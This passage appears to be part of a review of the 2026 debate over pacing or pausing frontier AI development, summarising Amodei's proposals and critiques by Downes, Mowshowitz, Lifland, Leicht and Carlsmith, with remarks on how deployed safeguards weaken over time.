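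Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that the measures match the risk Amodei describes. The commentary quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. This is a fair criticism of one company slowing down alone, but it applies less to evaluators, who could make a company's systems safer whatever its rivals did.

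*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. The first three could apply to systems already in use. The essay also states that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. It also depends on whether those safeguards still work a year later.

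Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

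Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei hopes that a year or two would help greatly, while Lifland doubts that researchers are that close. Evidence about existing controls can't settle that question, but the trouble developers have had keeping them working is a reason for caution.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing AI development from pausing it. Developers would speed up or slow down according to how well society was coping, but Leicht finds that nobody has worked out how to do this. A slower pace would mean fewer new models, and so fewer updates that leave a filter's threshold miscalibrated or introduce a fault. But each model would probably stay in use for longer, giving attackers more time to find ways past its safeguards and businesses more time to become dependent on it.

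In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that safe development requires progress in safety, the ability to judge how large a risk is, and restraint. A slowdown could provide time for the first two. That time would reduce harm from failed controls only if companies spent some of it testing and repairing models already in use. Under a plan like Lifland's, those models could remain the strongest available for many years.
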